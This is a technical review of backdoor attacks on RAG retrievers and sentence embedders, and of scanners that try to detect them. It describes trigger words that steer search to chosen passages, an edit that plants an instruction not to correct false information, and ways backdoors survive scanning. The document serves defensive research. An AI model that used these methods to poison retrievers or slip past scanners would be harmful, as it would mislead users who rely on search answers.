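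Some attacks have no general trigger. In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) edit a retriever's weights so that a few chosen questions fetch an instruction for the chatbot not to correct false information. *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes a similar attack that promotes chosen passages for chosen prompts and then repairs the retriever's behaviour on other prompts.

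### Where triggered queries go

All of these attacks need a malicious passage in the collection, but Xu, Hua and Xiao (September 2026) showed in *Backdoor in the Loop* that an attack can work without one. They studied agentic search, in which a language model sends several queries one after another and decides when it has read enough. The user's original question accompanies every query, so a trigger in the question stays active throughout. They attacked two retrievers, E5 and Contriever, without changing the collection, a copy of Wikipedia.

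The targeted backdoor makes the retriever return one existing article, about Pavia Cathedral, when a question contains the trigger word "author". The article was among the top three results in every round of searching for at least 99.8% of triggered questions. When asked for the name of the US president's helicopter, the system answered "Marine One" without the trigger. With the trigger, it answered "Leonardo da Vinci", a name that appears in the cathedral article.

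Their untargeted backdoor sends triggered queries to low-relevance passages, which can differ from query to query. They measured the damage with answer F1, the word overlap between the system's answer and the correct one. The trigger lowered F1 by 18.8 to 30.9 points, while F1 on clean questions changed by less than two points. F1 also dropped on 90 questions that already contained "author", so users can set off this backdoor without knowing it.

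Another version keeps the system searching. At its strongest setting, triggered questions took 78–88% more rounds and got worse answers. Xu and colleagues did not report detection tests for this version.

| Attack | What activates it | Where triggered queries go | Is there one word or phrase to find? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Rare token or common phrase | Several passages written for the attack | Yes |
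| Clop and Teglia | Subject of the query | One planted document | Perhaps "Alzheimer", but none for nutrition |
| Long and colleagues | Grammatical mistakes | Planted passages that contain mistakes | No |
| Li and colleagues | Common word in the query | Code with a chosen identifier | Yes, with a partner in the code |
| Dai and colleagues | A few chosen questions | Planted instruction | No |
| Xu and colleagues, targeted | Ordinary word | One existing article | Yes |
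| Xu and colleagues, untargeted | Ordinary word or symbol | Passages of low relevance | Yes |

### A search that rewards movement

Xu and colleagues also tried to find their own backdoors by trigger inversion. Their search puts one free vector u, a soft trigger, in front of each question and measures how far the question's embedding moves. For a question x and an encoder f, the movement is

D(x, u) = 1 − cos(f(x), f(x ⊕ u))

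where x ⊕ u is the question with the vector added. The movement runs from 0, if the embedding keeps its direction, to 2, if it reverses. The search minimises

L(u) = −average over x of [ D(x, u) − 0.5 · D_ref(x, u) ] + 0.01 · Ω(u)

D is the movement that u causes in the suspect retriever, and D_ref is the movement that u causes in a clean reference model. AMDET also relies on this comparison. The term Ω penalises u when its length differs from the average length of the vectors in the token table. The search also resets u to that length after every update, so Ω can have little effect.

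One run uses 128 questions and 120 updates. The defender needs the weights of both models but does not need labels, a list of target passages or access to the document collection.

Unlike DECREE's collapse loss, this loss never compares one triggered input with another. A vector that scatters the questions in all directions scores as well as one that gathers them at a single point. The loss therefore suits the untargeted backdoor, which has no single target embedding. The untargeted version of the sentence embedder backdoor in *Apple of Sodom* gives a triggered sentence the negative of its clean embedding. Since cos(−a, −b) = cos(a, b), triggered sentences are exactly as similar to one another as they were before, so there is no collapse to detect, but the movement D takes its highest possible value of 2.

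The weight of 0.5 on the reference model is questionable. Suppose the real trigger moves embeddings by 0.5 in the suspect model and 0.1 in the reference model. It scores 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. A nonsense vector that moves embeddings by 1.0 in both models scores 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.5, so the search would select it over the trigger, although it isn't evidence of a backdoor. With a weight of 1, the nonsense vector would score 0. Xu and colleagues don't explain their choice or test other weights.

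### From a recovered vector to a ranking of questions

After the search, the defender scores each question by the highest cosine similarity between u and the vector of any token in the question. If u is close to the vector for "author", questions containing that word rank highest. The defender can also look up the real tokens nearest to u, which may reveal the trigger.

The main test used 1,000 questions from MuSiQue, a collection of questions that take several steps to answer. Thirty contained the trigger, "author". Each of 200 runs searched for the trigger using 128 randomly drawn questions and was scored on the other 872, about 26 of which would contain it on average. Xu and colleagues used information about which questions contained the trigger only for scoring.

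They give AUROC on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 is guessing, and report the average distance from 50 over the runs. A distance of 38 corresponds to an AUROC of 88 or 12. At 12, the ranking separates the two groups in the wrong order, so a defender who investigates the top of the list would look at clean questions.

The table gives the distances for all seven detection methods in the study, including two inversion methods labeled "Neural Cleanse" and "PICCOLO".

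| Method | What it measures for each question | Untargeted backdoor | Targeted backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral Signatures | Position along the direction in which the embeddings vary most | 46.53 | 40.39 |
| Top-k instability | Change in the search results after adding a harmless word | 44.63 | 33.95 |
| Activation Clustering | Closeness to the smaller of two clusters of embeddings | 41.22 | 35.29 |
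| Inversion, "PICCOLO" entry | Closeness of any token to the recovered vector | 39.99 | 26.72 |
| Inversion, "Neural Cleanse" entry | Closeness of any token to the recovered vector | 38.23 | 24.98 |
| STRIP-style mixing | Variety of search results after mixing in other questions | 20.59 | 22.31 |
| RAP-style insertion | Movement of the embedding after adding a harmless word | 11.35 | 6.33 |

With 26 triggered questions among 872, a random ranking would land about 4.6 points from 50 on average, so even a useless method would not score exactly zero. Against that baseline, both inversion entries clearly detected the untargeted backdoor. The free vector in the "immensity" model landed nearest to "lankan", but the vector here must often have ended up close enough to the real trigger word for the ranking to work.

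On the targeted backdoor, the average distances from chance overstate how well the method works. They were 24.98 for the "Neural Cleanse" entry and 26.72 for the "PICCOLO" entry, but the average AUROCs were only 64.29 and 67.74, which are 14.29 and 17.74 points above chance. The difference comes from runs with an AUROC below 50, which ranked the questions the wrong way round. No run can be more than 50 points from chance, so there must have been at least 22 such runs out of 200 for "Neural Cleanse" and 18 for "PICCOLO", and a defender can't tell which runs they are.

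Some searches also fail on the untargeted backdoor. In a smaller test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions, eight of which contained "author", the "Neural Cleanse" entry averaged an AUROC of 90.15 with a standard deviation of 19.58. Since AUROC can't exceed 100, a spread that wide means a minority of runs did very badly. A defender could restart the search several times and keep the vector with the lowest loss, as LMSanitator does. Xu and colleagues instead scored every run separately.

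The targeted backdoor was harder to find, which is a little surprising because its effect is more regular. The inversion loss may explain this. The untargeted attack trains triggered queries to match the passages that score lowest for them, which should move their embeddings a long way. The targeted attack moves them toward the Pavia Cathedral article, which may be closer to a typical question. The loss also doesn't reward the targeted backdoor's most distinctive effect, that all the triggered questions end up near one article. Xu and colleagues did not test either explanation.

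### Simpler methods did better, with some help

Spectral Signatures beat inversion on both backdoors, although it uses no search and no reference model. It finds the direction along which the question embeddings vary most and scores each question by the square of its position along that direction. If a backdoor pushes some questions far along that direction, they get high scores.

This method and the clustering method work only if the pool already contains triggered questions. Inversion makes its own triggered inputs, so it could work from clean questions alone. The test doesn't measure this advantage, because every method ranked the same pool, which included triggered questions.

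Top-k instability had an AUROC of 16.05 on the targeted backdoor, so triggered questions tended to have more stable results than clean ones. This makes sense if the cathedral article stays the top result whatever harmless word the defender adds. A defender who expected a backdoor to make results less stable would have ranked most triggered questions as less suspicious.

As in DeDe's trial, most alarms would be false because triggers are rare. Xu and colleagues set an example threshold that 5% of the clean questions exceed. That gives about 48 false alarms among 970 clean questions, compared with at most 30 correct alarms. Reading the tokens nearest to the recovered vector would probably help a defender more than blocking every question above the threshold.

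### How little the trial covers

Every triggered question in the detection tests contains the same word, "author". It is a common English word that probably takes up one token, which is the easiest case for a search with one free vector. Xu and colleagues also showed that backdoors triggered by "how" and by the symbol "##" work, but the detection tests don't include them. A trigger that is a topic or a grammatical mistake would be harder to find. The search might find a vector that imitates the effect of a mistake, but scoring questions by their closest token would not help much when the mistake is a missing "the" or a wrong "a".

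The attacks cover E5 and Contriever, but the detection results seem to come from E5 alone. The answer scores that Xu and colleagues list for the untargeted backdoor before any further processing are identical to those of the E5 retriever with the "author" trigger. It is therefore unclear how well the search works on Contriever.

The "Neural Cleanse" and "PICCOLO" entries also use the same implementation, loss and scoring, and differ only in that they come from separate sets of runs. The implementation neither searches class by class for the smallest trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, nor optimises over a list of real words, as PICCOLO does. The results, 38.23 and 39.99, are best read as two measurements of one method, and they don't show how the original scanners would perform.

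The trial's most important limit is that it only separates questions and doesn't test whether a retriever is backdoored. Judging a downloaded checkpoint would require a score for the whole model, such as the lowest loss the search reaches, and a comparison of that score across many clean and backdoored retrievers. Xu and colleagues ran no such comparison, so the trial gives no recall or false positive rate for detecting backdoored retrievers. It also leaves open whether the search would find a vector with a large effect in a clean retriever, as AMDET's search did in OpenAI's clean CLIP encoder.

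The clean reference model also seems to be the same retriever the attacker started from, which is the ideal case. In practice, the closest available reference may differ more from the model being tested, and this search, like AMDET's, would then also reward differences caused by benign fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues list versions of BGE-M3, a popular retriever, that other people have adapted and uploaded, including one for Korean with 85,492 downloads.

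Xu and colleagues found that further training by the attacker lowered the inversion scores on both kinds of backdoor while the backdoors kept working.

Cleaning a suspect retriever without scanning it first is also unreliable. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the backdoored E5 on clean data for 5 to 30 epochs, in some cases after removing the smallest 30% of its weights. Even at the best point in each schedule, triggered questions scored 28.6 to 30.1 points below clean ones on one question set and 23.1 to 24.1 points below on the other.

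### Other checks on retrievers

Nobody else seems to have published a trial of trigger inversion on a dense retriever or a general sentence embedder in 2025 or 2026. The existing checks test something else.

Dai and colleagues argue that inversion is nearly impossible against their attack because the attack affects only a few chosen questions. They didn't run an inversion to confirm this, but the argument is convincing because a search over random questions looks for one vector that affects all of them, and their edit doesn't create one.

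Dai and colleagues also tried inspecting the weights. The singular values of a weight matrix measure how much it stretches its input in different directions, and earlier work on language models had found that planting a backdoor can concentrate the stretching in a few directions. Dai and colleagues compared an edited Contriever with two clean versions, assuming that the defender already knows which layers to examine. In all three models, the top 4 singular values held on average 9% of the total energy (a measure of the overall stretching), the top 8 held 11% and the top 32 held 20%, so the check could not distinguish the edited model from the clean ones. It covered only one editing method and one family of retrievers, so cruder backdoors may still be detectable this way.

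Li and colleagues tested Activation Clustering, Spectral Signatures and KillBadCode, a detector for poisoned code, against their attack on code search. These methods look for poisoned samples, not for a trigger in a trained encoder. KillBadCode caught every poisoned sample from an older attack, but all three did poorly against the new attack.

*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026) presents a scanner for language models that generate text. To avoid searching the huge number of possible token sequences, the scanner prompts the suspect model to reproduce examples from its poisoned training data, then searches those examples for fragments that could be the trigger. A retriever can't reproduce such examples because it outputs vectors, so a defender would need another way to narrow the search.

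## How a collapse search would have to change for sentence embedders and retrievers

A scanner for sentence embedders and retrievers could combine parts of existing methods, using DECREE's test for collapse with a search over tokens. Nobody seems to have built or tested this combination. Feng and colleagues didn't cover text triggers, and the search that Xu and colleagues ran on retrievers rewards movement, not collapse.

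### The objective and a score

DECREE looks for the smallest patch that makes unrelated images alike. The text version would look for the shortest token sequence t that makes unrelated sentences alike. The scanner takes N unrelated sentences, inserts t into each, and averages the similarity over all pairs of different sentences:

S(t) = average over p ≠ q of cos(f(xₚ ⊕ t), f(x_q ⊕ t))

Let S₀ be the same average without t. The collapse score measures how much of the remaining distance to perfect similarity t covers:

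C(t) = (S(t) − S₀) / (1 − S₀)

The scan then looks for the shortest t, in tokens, with C(t) ≥ β for some bound β. A score of 0 means t doesn't change the average similarity, and a score of 1 means every sentence gets the same embedding.

In DECREE's measurements on CIFAR-10 encoders, the trigger raised the clean encoder's average similarity from 0.2193 to 0.2922, which gives a score of 0.0729 / 0.7807 = 0.09. In the backdoored encoder, the average similarity rose from 0.2442 to 0.9904, which gives a score of 0.7462 / 0.7558 = 0.99.

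The score C(t) = 1 − (1 − S(t)) / (1 − S₀) is the share of the embeddings' spread that the string removes, where spread is the average squared distance from their mean. This holds because, for vectors of length 1, the spread is proportional to 1 − S. The trigger removed 9% of the spread in the clean encoder and 99% in the backdoored one.

### Unrelated texts already look alike

The score subtracts S₀ because many text embedders give unrelated sentences similar vectors. Ren, Sun and Liang (2025) averaged the embeddings of 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia in *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings*. The mean was often long, whereas it would be close to zero if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, and it hardly changed with the language or prompt. The squared length of the mean is the average similarity between sentences, as in DECREE's loss, so their figures give a baseline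 for each model. The last column shows the collapse score of a string that raises the average similarity to 0.80.

| Model | Length of the mean vector | Average similarity of unrelated sentences | Collapse score if a string raises it to 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5-large-instruct | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Snowflake-m | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| BGE-base-v1.5 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Nomic-v1 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
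| MiniLM-L6 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.79 |

These five models don't show how common a high baseline is, because Ren and colleagues deliberately added models with long mean vectors to their collection. They included only one with a short mean vector, MiniLM-L6, which was the most downloaded model in the July 2026 snapshot of Hugging Face.

The baseline also depends on the texts. *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (Ben-Tov and Sharif, 2024) compared toxic statements with unrelated search queries and found an average similarity of 0.685 for E5 and 0.016 for MiniLM. *Sticking to the Mean* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treated each token in the vocabulary as a separate text and found 0.743 for E5-base and 0.200 for MiniLM. A scanner should therefore measure S₀ on the same sentences it uses in the search.

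A fixed cosine similarity bound of 0.99 requires a larger change in some of these models than in others. Unrelated sentences are about 44 degrees apart in E5-large-instruct and about 88 degrees apart in MiniLM. The bound corresponds to an angle of 8 degrees, so a string has to reduce the angle by about 36 degrees in E5 and 80 in MiniLM. A shorter string may be enough in a clean E5 model, and a scanner that flags short strings would then flag that model only because its embeddings start closer together.

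Rescaling alone doesn't fix this when the bound is so strict. An average similarity of 0.99 becomes a collapse score of 0.96 for E5-large-instruct and 0.99 for MiniLM. These scores are nearly the same, so the scanner would still have to compare string lengths with those of clean models from the same family. Rescaling matters much more at lower bounds. With a raw bound of 0.70, E5-large-instruct would fail the scan even with no string inserted.

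Another way to remove the baseline is a correction that Ren and colleagues use to improve search and classification. It deletes each embedding's component along the mean direction and rescales the rest to length 1. This would be risky in a scanner because a backdoor could move the embeddings of triggered sentences towards that direction. If an embedding has a similarity of 0.99 with the mean direction, the part left over has a length of only 0.14. Rescaling it to 1 would magnify small differences between sentences and could hide the collapse.

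### Retriever backdoors may collapse only loosely

BadEncoder's loss keeps pulling triggered images towards the target until their similarity is close to 1. A retriever backdoor only has to put the attacker's passage at the top of the ranking. To plant their targeted backdoor, Xu and colleagues used a loss that compares the target with other passages in the training batch:

loss = −log [ exp(s*/τ) / Σ_d exp(s_d/τ) ]

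Here s* is the triggered question's similarity to the target passage, s_d is its similarity to passage d, and the sum includes the target. Suppose τ is 0.01 and 100 competing passages each score 0.1 below the target. Each competitor then contributes e⁻¹⁰, or about 1/22,000, as much as the target, and the loss is about 0.005. Training can reduce the loss very little from there, even if the similarity to the target is only 0.85.

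If two triggered questions each have a cosine similarity of 0.85 to the same vector, their similarity to each other could be as low as 2 × 0.85² − 1, or 0.45. It would probably be higher in practice, but a search that requires 0.99 could still reject the true trigger. If triggered questions in E5-large-instruct had an average similarity of 0.90, that average would fail DECREE's bound, while the collapse score would be 0.64. A bound around 0.5 might suit retrievers better, but setting it would require measurements on clean and backdoored models.

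### Counting tokens instead of area

DECREE divides the size of the patch by the size of the image. For text, the equivalent measure would be the trigger's share of the text, which would be misleading. A three-token trigger makes up 23% of the result when added to a ten-token text and 0.6% when added to a 500-token text, although an attacker types the same three tokens each time. The scan should therefore measure a trigger by its number of tokens.

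Without a limit on length, a search will always find a string that collapses the embeddings. BERT reads at most 512 tokens, so a long enough string at the start pushes the original sentence out of the input and makes all the texts identical, like a patch that covers the whole picture. Nobody has measured how many tokens it takes to collapse a clean embedder, but an experiment on a related attack suggests a limit for the search. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, built nonsense passages that rank highly for many questions. With 50 such passages, the attack reached the top 20 results for 63.5% of questions when each passage had 10 tokens, 81.6% with 20 tokens and 79.2% with 100. If inserted strings behave similarly, about 20 freely chosen tokens give a search most of its power over an embedder, so a scan should look for triggers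 well below that length.

### Searching one token at a time

The scanner doesn't need gradients to find single-token triggers because it can try the whole vocabulary. Chen and colleagues remove the BERT tokens that ordinary text can't produce, which leaves 23,699. Testing each of these on 128 sentences takes about 3 million short runs of the encoder.

They look for tokens that distort similarity in clean embedders by scoring every usable token on five pairs of sentences, then testing the best 2% thoroughly. A collapse scan could save compute the same way, by testing every token on 16 sentences and the best 474 on 1,000 sentences, which takes about 850,000 runs. It could also test PICCOLO's list of whole words this way. This sweep can't get stuck in a local optimum, so it should find a trigger such as "author" if the trigger causes enough collapse.

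Longer triggers need a search guided by gradients. GASLITE, the method of Ben-Tov and Sharif, seems the best starting point because they designed it for embedders. It writes a passage whose embedding is as close as possible to a chosen vector, such as the average of many queries:

1. It starts with a random string and makes 50 copies, each with one token changed at random.
2. It averages the gradients over the copies, which gives a better estimate of each token's effect than a single gradient.
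3. It picks 20 positions in the string. At each one, it tries the 128 most promising tokens and keeps the best.
4. It discards any string that would turn into different tokens when written out as text.

Leaving out the averaging, the multiple changes per round or the text check reduced the attack's success by 5% to 16%.

GASLITE needs a target vector, which a collapse search does not have. The average similarity is the squared length of the mean embedding, ‖ū‖², and its gradient with respect to ū is 2ū, so increasing it moves every sentence's embedding towards the current mean. The scanner could therefore use ū as the target and recompute it after each round. For a three-token string and 128 sentences, a round would take 3 × 128 × 128, or about 49,000, encoder runs, and 100 rounds would take 4.9 million.

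The search could still fail. Russinovich ran token searches on backdoored language models, with a score where lower is more suspicious. Searches from random starts stalled at scores 2.4 to 5,700 times that of the true trigger, and searches that started with part of the trigger made no further progress. A scanner should therefore confirm any clean verdict with a soft search of the same length.

### Averaging over a long text

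Many sentence embedders average the output vectors of all the tokens, which weakens the effect of any one token. Suppose the nine ordinary tokens of a question all have the same output vector a, and the trigger has an output vector v at right angles to a. Both vectors have length 1. The average then points along 9a + v, 6 degrees away from a. In a passage with 199 ordinary tokens, the angle is 0.3 degrees. To bring the embedding within 26 degrees of v (a cosine similarity of 0.9), v would have to be 19 times as long as a in the question and 411 times as long in the passage.

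A one-token trigger can't do much through averaging alone, so it has to change the other tokens' output vectors through attention. The POR attack on BERT's averaged output shows that a backdoor can do this. Chen and colleagues saw something similar in a clean embedder, Sentence-T5-base. They appended either a token that distorts its embeddings or a random token to 1,000 Wikipedia sentences. In the middle layers, the distorting tokens received attention weights above 0.4 much more often than the random ones, and the difference grew towards the final layers.

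If an embedder averages its token vectors, three tokens inserted into a nine-token question make up a quarter of the average, so even a clean embedder may give short texts similar vectors. Very long texts would remove that problem, but the scanner could then miss a backdoor that the attacker trained only on short questions. For a retriever, the shadow dataset should consist of questions of realistic length. For agentic search, each text should combine a user's question with a follow-up query. For a general-purpose embedder, the scanner could compute separate scores for sentences of about 10, 50 and 200 tokens. A string that collapses all three groups is more suspicious than one that collapses only the shortest.

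Some embedders use the output vector of one special token instead of an average. The calculation above doesn't apply to them, because the special token can take most of its content from the trigger no matter how long the text is.

### Two encoders in one retriever

A retriever may use separate encoders for questions and passages, and it ranks passages by comparing the encoders' outputs. If the trigger arrives in the user's question, as in the attacks of Xu and colleagues, the defender should scan the question encoder with questions as the shadow dataset. Scanning only the passage encoder could miss the backdoor. If the two encoders share weights, the defender needs to scan only one model, but should still format the texts as questions, because some retrievers expect different prefixes for questions and passages.

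The passage encoder is worth scanning if the attacker can add passages, because a trigger hidden in a passage could pull its embedding towards those of a popular kind of question. The scan would have to use passages as its shadow dataset. Passages are also longer, so averaging over their tokens weakens a short trigger.

The passage encoder can also help confirm what the scan finds in the question encoder. The defender uses it to embed a large collection, such as Wikipedia, then adds the recovered string to each question and looks up the top results. If the same article comes first for nearly all the questions, the string controls the search results, even when the questions' embeddings are only loosely collapsed. In the targeted attack by Xu and colleagues, that article would be the one about Pavia Cathedral. The check can't find a target passage that the attacker hasn't yet added to the collection,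 and a positive result doesn't by itself prove that somebody planted the weakness.

### Strings that work on clean embedders

AMDET found a natural backdoor in OpenAI's clean CLIP text encoder, and clean sentence embedders may have natural backdoors too. Two kinds of evidence are relevant, but neither measures collapse directly.

One comes from nonsense passages like those of Zhong and colleagues, who changed tokens in a 50-token passage to raise its similarity to a set of training questions, then added the passage to a collection and tested it on new questions. All the retrievers were clean. The table shows how often a single passage reached the top 20 results.

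| Retriever | Questions from Natural Questions | Questions from MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Contriever, fine-tuned on MS MARCO | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| DPR, trained on Natural Questions | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| DPR, trained on several datasets | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ANCE | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The alarming result for Contriever may be largely due to how it ranks passages. It takes the dot product of the query and passage vectors without first scaling them to length 1, so a passage with a very long vector can rank highly even if its direction doesn't closely match the query's. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's passages exploit this, and that retrievers using dot products are generally easier to attack than those using cosine similarity. A collapse score based on cosine similarity ignores length, so these passages might not affect it.

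Ben-Tov and Sharif's own test on about 7,000 varied queries was harder because it counted only the top 10 results. One GASLITE passage reached the top 10 for essentially none of the queries, and 100 passages reached it for 5% to 20% on most models. Among models that use cosine similarity, those with a high baseline were easier to attack, although the researchers don't claim the baseline is the cause. If this holds for inserted strings, clean E5 models would produce more false alarms than clean MiniLM models.

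A trigger is a string that makes many texts resemble each other, whereas an adversarial passage is a single text that resembles many questions. The "sticky tokens" that Chen and colleagues studied are closer to triggers. A token is sticky if inserting it eight times into one sentence of a pair, at the start, at the end or at random places, brings the pair's similarity close to the model's average, whichever sentences are used. They found 868 sticky tokens in 40 embedders from 14 families, with 2 to 103 per model. E5-base has 21, including "carpet" and "heating". About 7% of the 868 are special markers, such as the one that ends a text.

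It is unclear whether sticky tokens cause a collapse, because the researchers changed only one sentence in each pair. If a token sent every sentence to the same ordinary point in the embedding space, the similarity between changed and unchanged sentences would be close to the model's average, which is what the researchers measured. But a token that only slightly weakened each sentence's meaning could give a similar result in a model where all similarities are already close to the average.

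Their retrieval tests help tell these cases apart, because search can't work well if all the texts have the same embedding. The scores below are for retrieval on two collections, and higher is better.

| Embedder and collection | No insertion | Ordinary tokens inserted | Sticky tokens inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-base, SciFact | 45.76 | 44.58 | 26.76 |
| Sentence-T5-base, NFCorpus | 28.64 | 28.48 | 13.65 |
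| E5-base, SciFact | 71.88 | 71.36 | 70.95 |
| E5-base, NFCorpus | 37.09 | 37.15 | 37.01 |

The sticky tokens barely affected E5-base, so they can't have collapsed its embeddings. They roughly halved the scores in Sentence-T5-base, which suggests a partial collapse. A scanner that allowed eight-token triggers might well flag Sentence-T5-base, even though it is clean. Chen and colleagues didn't test a single copy of each token in the same way, so it isn't known whether the shortest triggers would cause the same false alarm.

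A clean reference model could remove some of these false alarms. The scanner would score a string by C(t) in the suspect model minus C(t) in the reference. A sticky token that scores 0.6 in both would get 0, while a planted trigger that scores 0.9 in the suspect and 0.1 in the reference would get 0.8. Subtracting the full reference score also avoids the problem with the weight of 0.5 in Xu and colleagues' search. Russinovich's results on a backdoored version of Google's Gemma-3-4B support this kind of control. The true trigger scored 0.395 in that model, far below the candidates' median of 2.00, but the same tokens scored an unremarkable 1.74 in the original model.

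The subtraction works only if both models have the same natural weaknesses. Chen and colleagues found that embedders from one family often share sticky tokens. But Zhong and colleagues found that passages built for Contriever succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on its fine-tuned version. A defender who scanned the original Contriever with the fine-tuned version as the reference could therefore find a string that affects only the original, even though both models are clean.

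### Which retriever backdoors the scan could reach

A collapse search is most promising when a fixed word or phrase sends every question to one passage, as in the targeted attack of Xu and colleagues. A sentence embedder that maps triggered texts to the embedding of one chosen sentence is a similar and probably easier case if the attacker trains it with a loss like BadEncoder's.

A fixed phrase with several targets would be harder to detect. In TrojanRAG, the target can depend on the type of question. Suppose a trigger sends five equally common types of question to five separate points, and the similarity between points is 0.2. A fifth of the pairs have a similarity of 1, so the average is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. With a baseline of 0.04, the collapse score is only 0.33, although the backdoor works perfectly. The scanner could score "who" questions, "when" questions and so on separately,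 but the defender would have to guess how the attacker grouped the questions.

The scan would fail if the triggered questions have no common target, as in the untargeted attack of Xu and colleagues. To cover this case, the scanner could add their displacement objective with little extra computation, since it already has each sentence's embedding with and without the string. It would then report two scores for each string, one for collapse and one for displacement.

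A collapse search can't find triggers that aren't fixed strings, such as grammatical mistakes, a writing style or a broad topic, and it can't detect a retriever edited to mishandle a few chosen questions. A topic with a characteristic word, such as "Alzheimer", might be an exception, because inserting the word could make an unrelated question look like one on the topic.

Trigger inversion in general has similar limits. Reese and colleagues report that inversion methods performed acceptably in more than half of the rounds of the TrojAI contest, but that they assume a small, consistent trigger and can struggle when several triggers lead to the same label. The contest models had labels to search for, so a label-free search would probably do worse.

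### An experiment to test it

A useful trial would need enough clean models to measure false alarms. If a scanner flags none of 15 clean models, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 18%, at the usual 95% confidence level. With 100 clean models the limit falls to 3%, provided the models are independent. Models fine-tuned from the same original are not, so the trial should use two groups:

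- About 40 public embedders from different families, like the collection Chen and colleagues scanned. Nobody can be sure that all of them are clean, but a flagged one would be worth investigating.
- 100 clean models that the testers fine-tune themselves, 20 from each of five originals. E5, BGE and MiniLM would cover high, middling and low baselines. Contriever would test the effect of a known weakness, and DPR would test a retriever with two encoders.

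DECREE's trial used 333 backdoored encoders, and 300 would be enough here to cover five original encoders, three trigger lengths (one, three and six tokens) and four kinds of target, with five training runs of each combination. The four kinds would be one existing passage, the embedding of an ordinary sentence, several passages that depend on the question, and no common target. The collapse score should miss most of the last group, which would show whether the movement score catches them. Making 300 backdoored models looks feasible, since Xu and colleagues trained each of their retrievers for two epochs on 27,500 clean examples and about 2,750 poisoned ones.

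The clean fine-tuned models should go through the same training as the backdoored ones, with ordinary examples in place of the poisoned ones. Otherwise the scanner might detect fine-tuning instead of backdoors. The trial should also include backdoors that work only some of the time, which DECREE's trial left out.

Several controls would help to explain the results:

- **The true trigger.** The testers know it, so they can compute its collapse score directly. If the score is high but the scan misses the model, the search is at fault. If the score is low, the objective is.
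- **Other strings.** Random strings and sticky tokens of the same length should go through every model, to show how high a harmless string can score.
- **The reference.** The testers should repeat the scan with the exact original model, with another fine-tuned version of it, and with no reference at all.
- **The shadow dataset.** One set of sentences should come from a different field, such as medicine or law, because an embedder may give texts from an unfamiliar field similar vectors.
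- **The threshold.** The testers should choose β and the maximum length on three of the five original models and apply them unchanged to the other two, and to the public embedders. As LMSanitator's tuning showed, a threshold that works on one model may not suit the next.

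## How often the scanners are right

Nobody has run a trial like this on sentence embedders, so a defender judging how far to trust a scanner's verdict has to start from the trials on other encoders. AMDET's false positive rates in the table below are calculated from its precision and recall, assuming that Wang and colleagues divided their clean models evenly among the set-ups.

| Scanner and model type | What it searches for | Clean reference model | Test models | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Who built the test models |
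|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE, image encoders | Small patch that makes all images' embeddings alike | Not needed | 333 backdoored, 111 clean | 99.1% | 1.8% | Feng and colleagues |
| LMSanitator, BERT and RoBERTa | Soft trigger that gives all texts the same unusual output | Not needed | 480 backdoored, 480 clean | 91.7% | 6.0% | Wei and colleagues |
| AMDET, CLIP text encoder | Soft trigger that makes a prompt's tokens alike | Needed | 600 backdoored, 600 clean | 91.2% | 13% | Wang and colleagues |
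| AMDET, LongCLIP text encoder | Same | Needed | 600 backdoored, 600 clean | 96.3% | 13% | Wang and colleagues |
| AMDET, SigLIP text encoder | Same | Needed | 600 backdoored, 600 clean | 79.2% | 0% | Wang and colleagues |
| Inversion on dense retrievers | Soft trigger that moves questions' embeddings | Needed | No test of whole models | Not measured | Not measured | Xu and colleagues |

In every row, the team that ran the scan also planted the backdoors. The last row has no rates because Xu and colleagues tested only whether scores separate triggered questions from clean ones, which they say is not "a model-level verdict".

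### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Three quarters of the encoders in DECREE's trial had backdoors, as did half of the models in the LMSanitator and AMDET trials. Backdoors are probably much rarer among the encoders that a defender downloads and scans. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that 1 encoder in 100 has a backdoor. Nobody seems to have measured the real share.

If a defender runs DECREE on 10,000 such encoders, the expected results are:

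1. 100 encoders have a backdoor. DECREE catches 330 in 333 of them, which is about 99.
2. 9,900 encoders are clean. DECREE flags 2 in 111 of them, which is about 178.
3. DECREE raises 99 + 178 = 277 flags in total, and 99 / 277 is about 36%.

Roughly one flag in three is right in this pool, compared with 330 of 332 in DECREE's own trial. The error rates are the same in both cases, but this pool has many more clean encoders that the scanner can wrongly flag.

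In general, if a share p of models have backdoors, and the scanner catches a share r of those and flags a share f of the clean ones, then

share of flags that are right = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

The next table applies this to three scanners. The AMDET figures are for the CLIP encoders with a text target, where recall was 91.67% and the false positive rate was about 13%.

| Share of models with a backdoor | DECREE | LMSanitator | AMDET on CLIP |
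|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | 94% | 87% |
| 1 in 10 | 86% | 63% | 43% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% | 13% | 6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

The false positive rate matters most here, since raising DECREE's recall to 100% would barely change the figures in its column. If 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, the false positive rate has to be about 1% or lower for at least half of the flags to be correct. To show that a scanner meets that limit, a tester would need to scan about 300 independent clean models without a false alarm.

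DECREE falsely flagged 2 of the 111 clean encoders in its trial, so its true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6.4% (95% confidence interval). A flag would be right 82% of the time at the low end and 14% at the high end. The false positive rate also depends on the encoder. Both false alarms came from the 30 clean ResNet-18 encoders, so for that network alone a flag would be right only about 13% of the time. For AMDET, the experiments on individual settings suggest a false positive rate of 31% on CLIP, which would lower the share of correct flags from 6% to 3%.

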